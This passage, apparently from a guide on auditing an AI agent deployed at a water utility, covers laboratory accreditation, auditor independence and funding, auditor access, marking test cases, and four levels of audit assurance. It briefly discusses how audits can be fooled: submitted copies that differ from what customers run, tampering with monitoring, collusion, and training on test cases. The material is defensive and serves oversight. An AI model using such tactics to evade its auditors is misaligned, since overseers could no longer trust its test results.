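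The kinds of attack that were missed are often more informative than the total number missed. If 11 of the 15 missed attacks came through contractors' remote access, but only 2% of the test attacks did, the testers may have recorded everything honestly but used the wrong mix of cases.

### Accreditation

The utility also needs a reason to trust the laboratory, the certifier and the auditor. Accreditation bodies assess such organisations against international standards, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories. NIST's *SOP 1 Calibration Certificate Preparation* (2019), a procedure that covers measuring instruments and refers to ISO/IEC 17025, requires a notice that the results apply to the sample as received when the customer supplied it. The same limit applies to software, so an accredited laboratory could test Qihoo's submission perfectly and learn nothing about what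 Qihoo's users were running.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products. DIN's *Conformity assessment* lists the standard's subjects as competence, consistent operation and impartiality, and a new edition of the standard reached the final-draft stage this year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds to the general rules for such bodies to ensure that they have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop or use AI. These audits check how a company manages AI and do not measure how many attacks its agent misses.

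Accreditation also covers only the activities on a laboratory's list. A laboratory accredited to test electrical safety may have no expertise in prompt injection, so the utility should ask whether the list includes tests of AI agents.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a further check on auditors of the most advanced AI companies, through a body like the one the United States set up to oversee company auditors after accounting scandals such as Enron. The new body could inspect audits, revoke an auditor's credentials and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions agree.

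### Who pays, and what the auditor may see

A supplier that pays for its own audit can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. Fixing the fee in advance helps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still believe future work depends on a favourable finding. Other professions limit the share of annual fees an auditor may earn from one client, often to 10% or 15%, and restrict auditors' consulting work for the companies they audit. By that principle, Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company staff who help a supplier close gaps before an AIUC-1 assessment should have no part in judging the result.

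Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund the audit instead. Brundage and colleagues think these options deserve attention but found little evidence about which works best. Several of them also have a stake in the question because they work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems. The simplest solution for the utility is to share the cost with the supplier's other customers and choose the auditor together.

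The antivirus industry relies more on disclosure. AMTSO's standard requires laboratories to publish who funded a test and what other services they offer that a vendor might have bought. It also states that it does not assure the accuracy of test results. Of the 15 people listed in its working group in 2019, ten represented security vendors and two represented test laboratories. A group with that balance has a strong interest in fair treatment of vendors, which is a somewhat different goal from protecting buyers.

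An independent auditor with poor access can find very little. The utility's auditor needs the full run log, the settings, the incident reports, interviews with the people who made exceptions, and permission to run new cases on the agent. The supplier may worry about its trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe how other industries address this concern, for example by letting auditors read sensitive files only on the company's premises. They say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

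Test cases need protection too. The supplier should promise not to read, keep or train on them. The auditor can also include a distinctive marker in each one. If a later model can complete the marker, it was probably trained on the cases.

### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels so that readers know how much they can conclude from an audit. They designed the levels for companies that develop the most capable AI models and describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

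| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to the system and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
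| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways to evade checks |

The utility's audit resembles level 2, because the auditor reruns tests and compares written rules with what people do. It covers one product instead of a whole company, so it should cost much less than $1 million. Even if it cost $1 million, 40 utilities with the same agent could split the cost and pay $25,000 each.

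At level 2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to remove that assumption, but in January Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 at best and level 4 late that year. Some deceptions are nevertheless easy to catch. An auditor could have found the difference in Qihoo's engines in an afternoon by comparing the settings on a few customers' computers with those of the submitted copy.

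Honest mistakes shared by the product and its tests can be harder to find. CrowdStrike's validator, for example, approved the faulty file of July 2024 because it relied on the same wrong number of inputs. An auditor who reran the validator would have got the same pass, with complete records and valid signatures. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and tests. At the utility, the auditor could write 20 new cases from recent incidents at other water companies and run them on the installed agent with its real log sources, which the supplier's testers may never have used.
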